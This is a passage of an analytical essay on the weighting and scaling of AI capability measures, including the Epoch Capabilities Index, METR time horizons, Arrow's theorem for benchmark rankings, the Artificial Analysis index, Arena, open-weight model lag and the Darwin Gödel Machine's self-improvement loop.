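Several other things could make the scores rise together. Krakauer mentions that laboratories train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, so the models may share strengths. Laboratories also work to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks, which has no close parallel in the testing of people. Finally, testers tend to replace a benchmark that all current models pass, or all fail, with one that can distinguish between them. The benchmarks that remain mostly test abilities that laboratories are currently improving.

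For a research loop, the reason for the correlation matters more than the correlation itself. In a contingent world, a loop that selected for mathematics would improve only mathematics. In a deep world, it would also improve advice, and A's supporters and B's supporters could share the result.

A correlation among existing models doesn't tell us which world a loop is in, because the loop will change what produces the scores. The number of digits a person can repeat from memory correlates weakly with general intelligence, but training on the test breaks that connection. Gregory Lewis (2026) observes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that a memory athlete who trains until they can repeat hundreds of digits doesn't become a superintelligence.

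As a rough illustration, suppose a loop generates many candidates and keeps one that scores two standard deviations above their average in mathematics. If mathematics and advice scores correlate at 0.7 among those candidates, we should expect the winner to be 1.4 standard deviations above average in advice. If they correlate at −0.5, as they do among the parent, A and B, we should expect it to be one standard deviation below average. The risk depends on the correlation among the candidates the loop generates, but the published studies measured it among finished models from many laboratories.

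Some evidence suggests that the two can differ. Hardy and colleagues estimated how tuning affects performance on each benchmark after setting aside general ability. Tuning a model to follow instructions strongly raised the part of its performance specific to an instruction-following test, and seemed to lower the part specific to a test of informal reasoning about stories. They present the second effect as a possible trade-off, and their estimate of it was much less stable than that of the first. Still, if a loop could change only how a fixed model is tuned, raising the model's score on one test might lower its score on another, even when the two tests are positively correlated.

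### Can the general factor supply the weights?

The general factor is one candidate for a neutral measure, because its weights come from the data and nobody has to decide whether proving theorems matters more than giving advice.

However, somebody has to choose which tests go into the analysis. Suppose they choose five mathematics tests and one advice test, with the same correlations as before (0.8 between tests of the same kind and 0.3 between tests of different kinds). The first principal component then gives mathematics 92% of the total weight, which favours A. Mathematics would get only 83% if every test counted equally, but the component gives more weight to tests that correlate strongly with the others. With five advice tests and one mathematics test, advice gets 92% of the weight and the result favours B.

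The method finds whatever the chosen tests have most in common. That can be very useful for predicting scores on similar tests, but it may not be what matters most.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Agreement about order would still leave open how much better one model is than another. People who say that progress is speeding up, or that a new model was only a small step, need a scale on which the size of a gap means something. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out a method of placing models and benchmarks on one such scale, and it became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

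score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b))).

C_m is the model's capability (its ECI), and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α_b measures how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own difficulty. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

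Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the benchmark scores. For each model, it reports a range that should contain the ECI with 90% probability. Epoch sets the scale's zero and unit by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. So an ECI of 150 doesn't mean that a model is 15% more capable than one with 130.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and their colleagues assume, mainly for simplicity, that one number can represent a model's capability, though they write that this is "of course not the case". Epoch AI also publishes separate figures for areas such as mathematics and software. A model with a general ECI of 155 can perform in mathematics like a model with an ECI of 160, and a very specialised model may get a low ECI even if it excels at its speciality.

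Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. If that is right, the ECI is an interval scale, and it makes sense to ask whether models are gaining more points per year than they used to.

### Where the intervals come from

Lewis argues that the intervals come from the curve assumed in the equation, and that the scores can't confirm that curve. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 73% and 88% on the same benchmark. The sizes of the two gains depend on how we think ability turns into scores. The units below differ from row to row, so the gains can only be compared within a row.

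| Assumed relation between ability and score | First gain | Second gain | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 23 | 15 | Slowing |
| Logistic curve, as in the ECI | 1.0 | 1.0 | Steady |
| Lopsided curve, score = e^(−e^(−ability)) | 0.79 | 0.90 | Accelerating |

All three put the models in the same order. The benchmark data in the original paper don't show which curve is right. Lewis notes that a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, fitted the data as well as the logistic curve did, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4%. Epoch's 90% ranges don't include this uncertainty, because Epoch calculates them on the assumption that the logistic curve is right.

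Lewis considers the exact shape of the curve a fairly minor problem, since changing it would alter particular gaps more than the overall picture. He worries more that benchmarks change along with the models. If progress slowed while new benchmarks separated models more and more finely, scores could keep climbing at the old rate. The ECI can distinguish this from steady progress only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has exactly the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

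Lewis offers the apparent acceleration of 2024 as a possible example. The ECI has risen faster since the middle of that year, about when reasoning models and many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. The new models may have improved faster in general, or testers may have begun to test what those models were especially good at. The second explanation is like raising the weight of mathematics in the comparison of A and B just as the systems start to specialise in it. Lewis is right to call his evidence "far from conclusive", because a real acceleration measured by sharper tests would look the same.

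One could try to avoid the assumed curve by using only benchmarks with equal slopes. A one-point gain would then multiply a model's odds of answering correctly by the same amount on every question, much as a fixed lead in chess ratings implies the same odds of winning at any level. That would be an interval scale, but as Lewis says, it would measure how well models answer those questions. If I get six out of ten on a mathematics quiz and you get four, my odds of answering correctly are more than twice yours, but that doesn't mean I am twice as good at mathematics.

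### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability in units of time, which seem to need no interpretation. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a logistic curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from that time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. If the horizon is one hour and the curve has a slope of 1 on a natural logarithmic scale, the agent succeeds at about 67% of half-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

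In METR's original data, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Time has a true zero and equal units, so it seems reasonable to call this exponential progress. However, METR (2026) says that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are included, and that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

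An extra hour of time horizon need not always represent the same amount of extra ability. Lewis points out that Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this single update would be a greater advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. Using the horizon for 80% success, the update would be only 40% as large as all earlier progress, but even that seems far too much for a minor version update.

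Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in the horizon may come from how people take longer over harder tasks. Each time a task gets a step harder, the time a person needs seems to multiply rather than grow by a fixed amount. METR's own engineers did tasks from its code about ten times as fast as the people it hired to do them, and few would say that the engineers were ten times as able. On this view, the logarithm of the horizon is a better measure of ability than the horizon itself, and exponential growth in hours means steady growth in ability. Lewis also considers the opposite possibility, that ability really grows exponentially and our intuitions compress it, as our ears compress loudness.

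### Is progress accelerating?

Epoch AI reports that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. The same models can therefore appear to improve steadily on the ECI and at an accelerating rate on the time horizon. If that relation held exactly and four models came out a year apart, each scoring 5 points higher on the ECI than the last, the time horizon would double each year.

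| Year | ECI | Gain in ECI | Time horizon in hours | Gain in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | | 1.0 | |
| 1 | 136 | 6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 141 | 5 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 145 | 4 | 8.0 | 3.4 |

Progress is slowing when measured by the ECI and accelerating when measured by the time horizon, though neither measurement is mistaken. Chalmers's point that rescaling can make an intelligence explosion disappear also applies to the graphs people now use to argue about one.

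The ECI and METR's horizons both began rising faster in 2024, even after taking the logarithm of the horizon. Two measures would be better evidence than one if they were independent, but Lewis thinks these may share a flaw. METR combined sets of short and long tasks, and a long task is often a chain of short steps. An agent that completes each step 90% of the time completes ten in a row 35% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%. Success on long tasks therefore responds more sharply to small improvements, so a model that improves steadily will seem to speed up when it moves from the short tasks to the long ones.

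Combining the tasks into one score can also lower a system's score when it does better. Lewis finds that if Opus 4.6's results are edited so that it succeeds at every short task it failed, its 50% time horizon falls by about a quarter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it passes 50% at a shorter task length, although the 80% horizon goes up. A loop that selected successors by the 50% horizon could therefore reject one that did at least as well on every task and better on some.

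People can judge that some gaps between models are larger than others, as well as rank the models. Hardly anyone would deny that the step from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 was larger than the one from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Lewis therefore thinks some rescalings are better than others, but that no existing scale is good enough to settle claims about acceleration. He finds economic measures the least bad, because the price people will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, even if it doesn't show how much more capable the model is. On this measure, the size of an improvement depends on what buyers want to do with the model.

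Some claims about the pace of progress don't need an interval scale. If one laboratory reaches a certain ECI in January and another reaches it in July, the second is six months behind at that level. That would remain true if we squared every score or took its logarithm, because the lag depends only on the order of the models and their dates. The lag can still differ between domains, and might be six months in mathematics but two years in advice.

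## Combining benchmarks into a ranking

When tests rank models differently, someone has to combine the results to say which laboratory is behind. The same problem arises in elections, and scholars have worked on it since the eighteenth century. If we treat each test as a voter and each model as a candidate, a collection of tests is an election in which every voter ranks all the candidates.

### Arrow's theorem

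In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied his theorem to AI. In terms of tests and models, the conditions are:

1. The rule gives a result for any rankings the tests might produce, so its designer can't assume that the tests will mostly agree.
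2. The result ranks every pair of models and contains no circles, such as X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X.
3. If every test puts one model above another, so does the result.
4. No single test settles every comparison regardless of the others. Arrow called such a voter a dictator.
5. The order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two, so adding or removing a third model can't reverse them. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

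Every familiar rule breaks at least one of these conditions. Ranking models by the most trusted test alone makes that test a dictator in the theorem's sense. Comparing models two at a time, and ranking each pair by the majority of tests, can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each model's ranks are averaged, a third model's results can reverse the order of two others. Sen's intersection method avoids the theorem's conclusion by leaving some pairs unranked.

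Independence is the most demanding condition because rankings contain little information. A mathematics ranking shows that A beat B, but not whether A won by 30 points or by one. The number of models ranked between them is a rough clue to the size of the gap, but independence rules out using that number.

Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tests and three models, here called X, Y and Z. The rule counts how many times each model beats another. They then add a fourth model, N.

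| Tests | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, N, Z |
| 5 to 7 | Y, Z, X | Y, N, Z, X |
| 8 and 9 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, N |

Before N is added, X and Y have 10 wins each and Z has 7. Afterwards, Y has 19, X has 16 and Z has 9. Y is now ahead of X because it beats N on every test, while X loses to N on three. The order of X, Y and Z on each test is unchanged.

The theorem doesn't apply to a research loop that only compares two systems at a time, because a majority of tests can't rank two systems in a circle. But this doesn't help much with A and B, since they win one test each and neither has a majority.

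### Adding scores instead of ranks

Many benchmarks average scores and ignore ranks. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover them, because it concerns rules that use only rankings. System A's average stays at 75 whether or not anyone tests a third system. But averaging sets how many points on one test are worth a point on another, and neither test determines what that number should be.

Zhang and Hardt point out that one test can dominate an average without anyone intending it. Suppose a group of models scores between 20 and 90 on a coding test and between 70 and 75 on a reading test. Their averages will follow the coding scores almost exactly, which makes the coding test nearly a dictator. Even when the scores on both tests are equally spread out, one test may be easier to improve on, and developers can then raise their average more by working on that test.

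An obvious remedy is to rescale each test so that the best system gets 100 and the worst gets 0. For A, B and their parent, this makes A's scores 100 and 0 and B's scores 0 and 100, so they tie at an average of 50. Suppose someone adds a weak system that scores 0 in mathematics and 60 in advice. The bottom of the mathematics scale falls from 60 to 0, so B's 60 points in mathematics now become 67 instead of 0, while A still gets 100. B's average rises to 83 and A's stays at 50. A third model has again changed how A and B compare, which adding scores was supposed to prevent. The organiser can avoid this by fixing the top and bottom of each scale in advance, but then has to decide where to put them.

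### Diverse benchmarks are more sensitive

Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily the rankings from real benchmarks change. They compared each benchmark's diversity with its sensitivity. Diversity is how much the order of the models differs between the benchmark's tests, from 0 when every test gives the same order to 1 when the orders are unrelated. Sensitivity is how far the final ranking can move after changes that don't alter the order on any single test.

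For benchmarks that average scores, the change replaces some of the correct answers in the answer key with random ones. Doing this to half of the mathematics test would shrink A's lead over B on that test from 30 points to 15. A would still come first in mathematics, but B's average would now be 7.5 points higher than A's. Zhang and Hardt searched for the combination of such changes that would disturb each ranking most.

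| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move, as a share of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

GLUE and SuperGLUE consist of fairly similar language tasks, while OpenLLM mixes mathematics, science questions and common sense. Task diversity and the share of model pairs whose order reversed correlated at 0.96. Among eleven benchmarks that combine ranks, the more diverse ones also tended to be more sensitive to adding weaker models to a comparison of the top fifth. No real benchmark balanced diversity and sensitivity noticeably better than a mixture of two useless extremes, one that repeats a single test a hundred times and one that assigns scores at random.

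These figures describe the worst case, found by a search that may leave only 1% of a test's answers intact, which almost removes the test. Zhang and Hardt call such changes irrelevant because they don't alter the order of models on the test. But cutting the effective weight of mathematics to a hundredth would matter to someone who thinks mathematics is the most important part of intelligence. OpenLLM's diversity may also be partly noise, since almost anyone could submit a model to it.

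The result establishes that a broad benchmark's ranking must depend on its weights. If the benchmark covers abilities as different as proving theorems and giving advice, the weights will decide many of the comparisons.

### A circle of three models

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, asked how often these problems occur and when they disappear. They used results for 23 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In their study the voters are different measures of the same answers, such as accuracy, response time and length. Three of the models got these results on formal logic:

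| Model | Accuracy | Time in seconds | Length in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. No model therefore beats both of the others on most measures. A loop that switched to any model that was better on two of the three measures could go from GPT-3.5 to Qwen1.5, then to GPT-4, then back to GPT-3.5, and count every switch as an improvement.

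The example also shows that counting votes ignores how much each difference matters. GPT-4's accuracy is 25 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5's, and this gets one vote. Its answers are also about a sixth of a byte longer, which gets one vote too, though it could hardly matter on a multiple-choice test.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such circle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They also tested whether adding a model could reverse the order of the others. In each subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added one less accurate model. The order of at least two of the original 15 changed in 44 subjects. In world history, for instance, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all of them, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than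 GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude 3 Opus's rank on time by one place without changing GPT-3.5's.

These numbers make combined rankings look less reliable than they usually are, because they include every subject in which at least one combination of models and measures produced a circle. Three measures out of six and three models out of 23 can be combined in about 35,000 ways, so each subject had many chances to produce one. Gordienko and colleagues also tested how often a majority vote gives a consistent ranking for a given choice of models and measures. They tried 83 sets of models and 42 sets of measures in all 57 subjects, for a total of 198,702 elections. The majority vote was consistent in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. Circles became more common with more candidates. With three measures, the vote was consistent 98% of the time for three models and 80% of the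 time for nine.

The choice of measures made a large difference too.

| Three measures used | Consistent majority rankings |
|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 100.00% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.84% |

The perfect result is less impressive than it looks because the accuracy measures differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow. Using three of them is like asking one voter three times. When two of them are combined with one measure of efficiency, the two usually agree and outvote it. The ranking is then consistent because accuracy is almost a dictator, meaning that it nearly determines the ranking alone. Only the bottom row involves a real conflict between aims, and about one ranking in five fails there.

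All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the percentages might be quite different for current models on harder tasks. But a circle can arise among models of any age, because it needs only three systems with different strengths and at least three measures.

### Why majority voting often works

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, but real measures don't produce every possible set. Gordienko and colleagues tested three patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking. In the first, the measures rank the models almost identically. In the second, all the measures agree on how to split any group of models into a better part and a worse part. The third is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948.

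Rankings are single-peaked if we can arrange the models along a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. For example, the line might run from small models to large ones, with speed highest at the small end and accuracy highest near the large end. On the study's questions about human ageing, the rankings of three models are single-peaked when the models are ordered GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5.

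| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4-1106 |
| Length | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-1106 |

Each of the three measures favours a different model, but comparing the models in pairs still gives a consistent ranking. GPT-4-0613 beats each of the others on two measures out of three, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4-1106 by the same margin.

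This always works with an odd number of measures. When each measure's top-ranked model is marked on the line, the model at the middle mark beats every other model on a majority of measures. Against any rival to its right, it wins on the middle measure and on every measure whose top model is further left, because the rival is further from that top model in the same direction. Together, these measures are a majority. The same argument works for rivals to its left. With the winner removed, the rankings of the remaining models are still single-peaked, so repeating the argument gives second place, and so on down to the last model, until the ranking is complete.

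The three models in the formal logic example can't be arranged in such a line. Each measure's ranking would have to fall on either side of its top model, so no measure could rank the middle model last. But GPT-3.5 comes last on accuracy, GPT-4 on time and Qwen1.5 on length, so none of them can go in the middle.

Single-peakedness makes a ranking consistent but not neutral. Gordienko and colleagues note that a developer who cares more about accuracy can count it several times, and the rankings stay single-peaked. If accuracy gets three votes in the example about ageing, and time and length get one each, GPT-4-1106 goes from last to first. Both rankings are free of circles, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. People who disagree about how much accuracy matters will choose differently.

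When none of the three patterns holds, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking directly whether the majority gives a consistent ranking, then looking for one model that beats all the others, and failing that, making a shortlist. The shortlist is the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets with seven older machine-learning methods, judged on accuracy and two kinds of computing time. Only four datasets fitted one of the patterns, but 40 had a consistent ranking, and another 21 had a single winner. In 18 of the other 19, the shortlist left out at least one method. This procedure suits a research loop well, because the loop needs a system to keep and has little use for a full ranking. But choosing from the shortlist still depends on what the builders want.

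### The Artificial Analysis index

Anyone who publishes a ranking has to settle these matters. One of the most widely quoted rankings, the Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis, is a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four categories, with each category worth 25%.

| Category | Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 15% |
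| | AutomationBench-AA | Tasks in office software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Reasoning about long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 | Research-level physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 15% |
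| | HLE-Diamond | Expert questions | 10% |

Artificial Analysis calls the index a "helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence" and warns that it may not suit every use. The company tests models in sixteen languages and on conversations about health, but leaves those results out of the index. A system like B, which improved only at giving advice, would therefore gain much less than one that improved at science or coding.

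The index makes it unusually easy to see how much a gain on one benchmark counts relative to a gain on another. AA-Briefcase compares models in pairs and gives them chess-style ratings with no natural maximum. The company subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a gain of 100 rating points raises the normalised score by five percentage points. After weighting, that adds as much to the index as a gain of 7.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The company keeps this conversion fixed when new models arrive, which avoids the problem with rescaling, but it may revise the numbers as models improve. Within AA-Omniscience, getting facts right counts for 10% of the index and not inventing answers counts for 5%, though a hospital might want those weights reversed.

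The total doesn't show how models differ across benchmarks. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index in October, six different models each led at least one of its nine benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 58 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Claude led FrontierCode by four percentage points, and Astra led Terminal-Bench-Science by four. Moving one percentage point of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science would narrow Claude's overall lead by only 0.08 points. Closing a one-point gap would therefore require moving 12.5 of the 15 percentage points of weight given to FrontierCode. Small changes to these two weights wouldn't change which model comes first, unless the gap before rounding was much smaller than one point.

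Including cost would change the comparison much more, but the index gives it no weight. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only a few points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol but cost about $10 per task, compared with about $1.27 for Sol. Neither model is better on both score and price, so the choice between them depends on the buyer's budget.

### Errors, gaming and weights

Artificial Analysis has changed the index many times, sometimes to correct mistakes. In September 2026 the company found that one coding test was failing correct but slow programs, so it raised the time limit from 60 seconds to 300 and rescored the answers. In November it rescored the physics problems after their authors had improved the grading. Someone who cares mainly about mathematics and someone who cares mainly about advice can both accept such corrections, whichever model gains from them.

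Some weighting choices were meant to prevent gaming, which means raising a score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. If the questions are public, a developer can train a model on them, on purpose or by accident. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave this as a reason for putting more weight on private questions in its September update, and 60% of version 5 uses private questions or withheld answers. People who value different abilities can still agree that gaming should be prevented.

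The company has also changed the index's weights, each time based on its judgement of what a general measure should emphasise, though nobody had found an error in the old weights. At the start of 2026, tasks for agents made up 25% of the index. In June the company raised their share to 34% "to further emphasize agentic tasks". In October it returned to four equal categories and renamed the agent category "knowledge work". A customer who uses models only to answer questions could reasonably have objected to the June change.

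A single update can mix all of these. The September update also dropped a science test because the best models were already close to the maximum score. The reason was technical, but the company then had to give the test's weight to something else. Moving weight to private tests makes cheating harder, but it also gives more weight to whatever subjects those tests cover. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), who lists the scores in a public gallery of models, therefore stores them by version. He warns that a difference between scores from two versions may come from changes in the tests as well as from the models.

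### Arena

Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by its visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two models without seeing their names, and votes for the better one. A statistical model uses the votes to give each AI model a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. A model with a 100-point lead is predicted to win about 64% of the votes.

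In Arena's ranking, the weight of mathematics depends on how many of the visitors' requests concern it, so nobody at Arena has to choose one. Suppose model A wins 70% of the votes against model B on mathematics and 30% on advice. If 60% of the requests concern mathematics and the rest advice, A wins 54% of all votes and ranks above B. If only 40% concern mathematics, A wins 46% and ranks below B. The visitors are volunteers with an interest in chatbots, and they mostly judge an answer within minutes. They may never learn whether a proof had a gap or whether advice about a debt worked out. Their votes are good evidence of what they like to read, which isn't quite the same as evidence of general intelligence.

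In 2024 Arena's researchers checked whether voters were rewarding style. They added each answer's length and its use of headings, bold text and lists to the statistical model, and found that length had the strongest effect. The correction subtracts the effect of style from a model's lead. Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes, a lead of 70 points, and its answers are so much longer that length alone would win 58%, a lead of 56 points. Its corrected lead is 14 points. Arena later made the corrected ranking its default.

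Whether this corrects an error depends on why people prefer long answers. If padding only makes an answer look thorough, voters would want to discount it once they noticed. But a longer answer may be more thorough, and headings can make instructions easier to follow. The statistical model can't separate these cases, so it removes some real quality along with the padding. Someone has to decide whether clear layout is part of a good answer, and people who use chatbots for different purposes may disagree.

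The best-known dispute about Arena was over whether companies could game its rankings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that Arena let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's votes, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. Companies could use this data to train models that voters would like. Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors, and that it had openly offered pre-release testing to any developer who wanted it.

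Testing many versions of a model can raise its score in two ways. The first is luck. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a typical error of 10 points, the highest-rated version will appear about 20 points better than it is. Collecting fresh votes after release removes that advantage, and so would publishing every result. The second is finding the version that voters like most. Fresh votes won't remove this advantage, because the preference is real. In April 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, came second on Arena, but the version Meta had released to the public ranked far lower when Arena tested it. Arena could fix this mismatch by requiring companies to submit the model they release. That rule wouldn't help if a company released a model designed to please voters. Critics of such a model have to argue that pleasing voters should count for less,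 and some of its users will disagree.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download a model with open weights and run it on their own computers, so many people want to know how far these models trail the best closed ones. The gap depends heavily on how it is measured. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* said that open models had "caught up on capability and price", because the best of them was three points behind the leader on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. In late October, the gap was still three points on version 4.3 but 12 points on version 5.

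Part of that increase comes from the scale. The new tests spread scores out more, even for a single model run with different amounts of reasoning. The difference between GPT-6.1 Sol's lowest and highest settings grew from 10 points to 20, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's grew from 20 to 29. Stretching a three-point gap in the same proportions would make it four to six points. The rest probably reflects what the new tests cover. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about 30 percentage points behind the best closed models on expert questions and scientific research tasks, but it came first of all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0. (Its developer had not yet released the weights.)

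Measuring the gap as a length of time avoids the stretching. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used Artificial Analysis scores to work out how long open models took to reach a level that closed ones had already reached. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. But *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's findings, reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly and, as of October 16, six to seven months in cybersecurity. In May, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

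The difference between three months and six to seven may not come from the measures alone, because the models and dates differ too. Epoch AI's best open model in cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, while Raschka's top model seven weeks later was Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is fairer for the same evaluators to test one model at one time, as CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, did with the earlier GLM-5.2. CAISI found the model's overall ability similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, and its cybersecurity ability similar to that of one from February 2026. On those tests the open model was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in overall ability, the opposite of what the other figures suggest.

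Even a ranking limited to cybersecurity depends on how much weight each kind of task gets. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that leading open models are four to seven months behind the frontier. The same open model matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but only one from November 2025 on longer tasks. Someone who fears that criminals will use open models to run whole attacks should give more weight to the longer tasks, while a company that wants help with small security checks should give more weight to the narrow ones. They can choose different weights without thinking the other is mistaken. Neither result shows how far behind open models are in general.

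One part of the disagreement may have a factual answer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open models were eight to ten months behind closed ones on private tests but only four to six months behind on public ones. Their developers may have trained them on the public questions, or the private tests may cover abilities in which open models are weaker. Researchers could test this with new, private questions as similar as possible to the public ones. If open models did much worse on the new questions and closed models didn't, the public scores had overstated the open models' abilities. If the lag stayed at four to six months, the original private tests were measuring other abilities, and people would have to decide how much those should count.

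## What automated AI research loops count as improvement

People who read a leaderboard can ignore its weights and choose a model for their own reasons, but in a research loop the evaluator's score determines which system builds the next one, so its weights affect every later version. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe one such loop, a practical relative of Schmidhuber's theoretical program. They let a program rewrite its own code and tested each new version on programming tasks.

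### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The program begins as a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The language model never changes. The agent may rewrite the software around it, including its tools, its instructions and the order in which it works. In the main experiment, a round went like this:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
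2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a successor.
4. The successor attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to 200 in total.
5. The successor joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the program discards it.
6. The next round begins, until there have been 80.

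Zhang and colleagues decided what counted as improvement before the first round. They tested agents on SWE-bench, where an agent repairs existing Python projects, and in a separate experiment on Polyglot, where it mostly writes new programs in several languages. They also wrote the rule for choosing parents and required every agent to be able to edit code. The agents couldn't change any of this. They could choose which feature to add, but they based their proposals on their own failures in the tests, so the tests influenced what the agents tried as well as how they scored.

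A successor with B's skill at giving advice would score no higher for it here, and the program would discard it if it could no longer edit code. That rule is reasonable for producing programmers. Zhang and colleagues regard benchmark gains as necessary but not sufficient signs of progress towards general AI.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent from the SWE-bench run | Best agent from the Polyglot run |
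|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks in the run | 14.0% | – | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 28.9% | 30.7% |

The best agents could edit files more precisely, make several attempts at a task and ask a language model to pick the best attempt. The gain over the starting agent was 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to evaluate the agents, but only 16.5 on the whole benchmark. The starting agent did equally well on both sets, so the extra points probably came from picking an agent that happened to suit those 50 tasks.

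### Did the agents get better at improving?

Zhang and colleagues argue that changing an agent's code is a programming task, so a better programmer should be better at improving itself. To test this, they ran a version in which the starting agent made all the changes instead of handing the job to its successors. Its gains came early and soon tapered off, while the full program kept improving. This is good evidence that the later agents were better at making the next change, if "better" means a higher score on programming tests.

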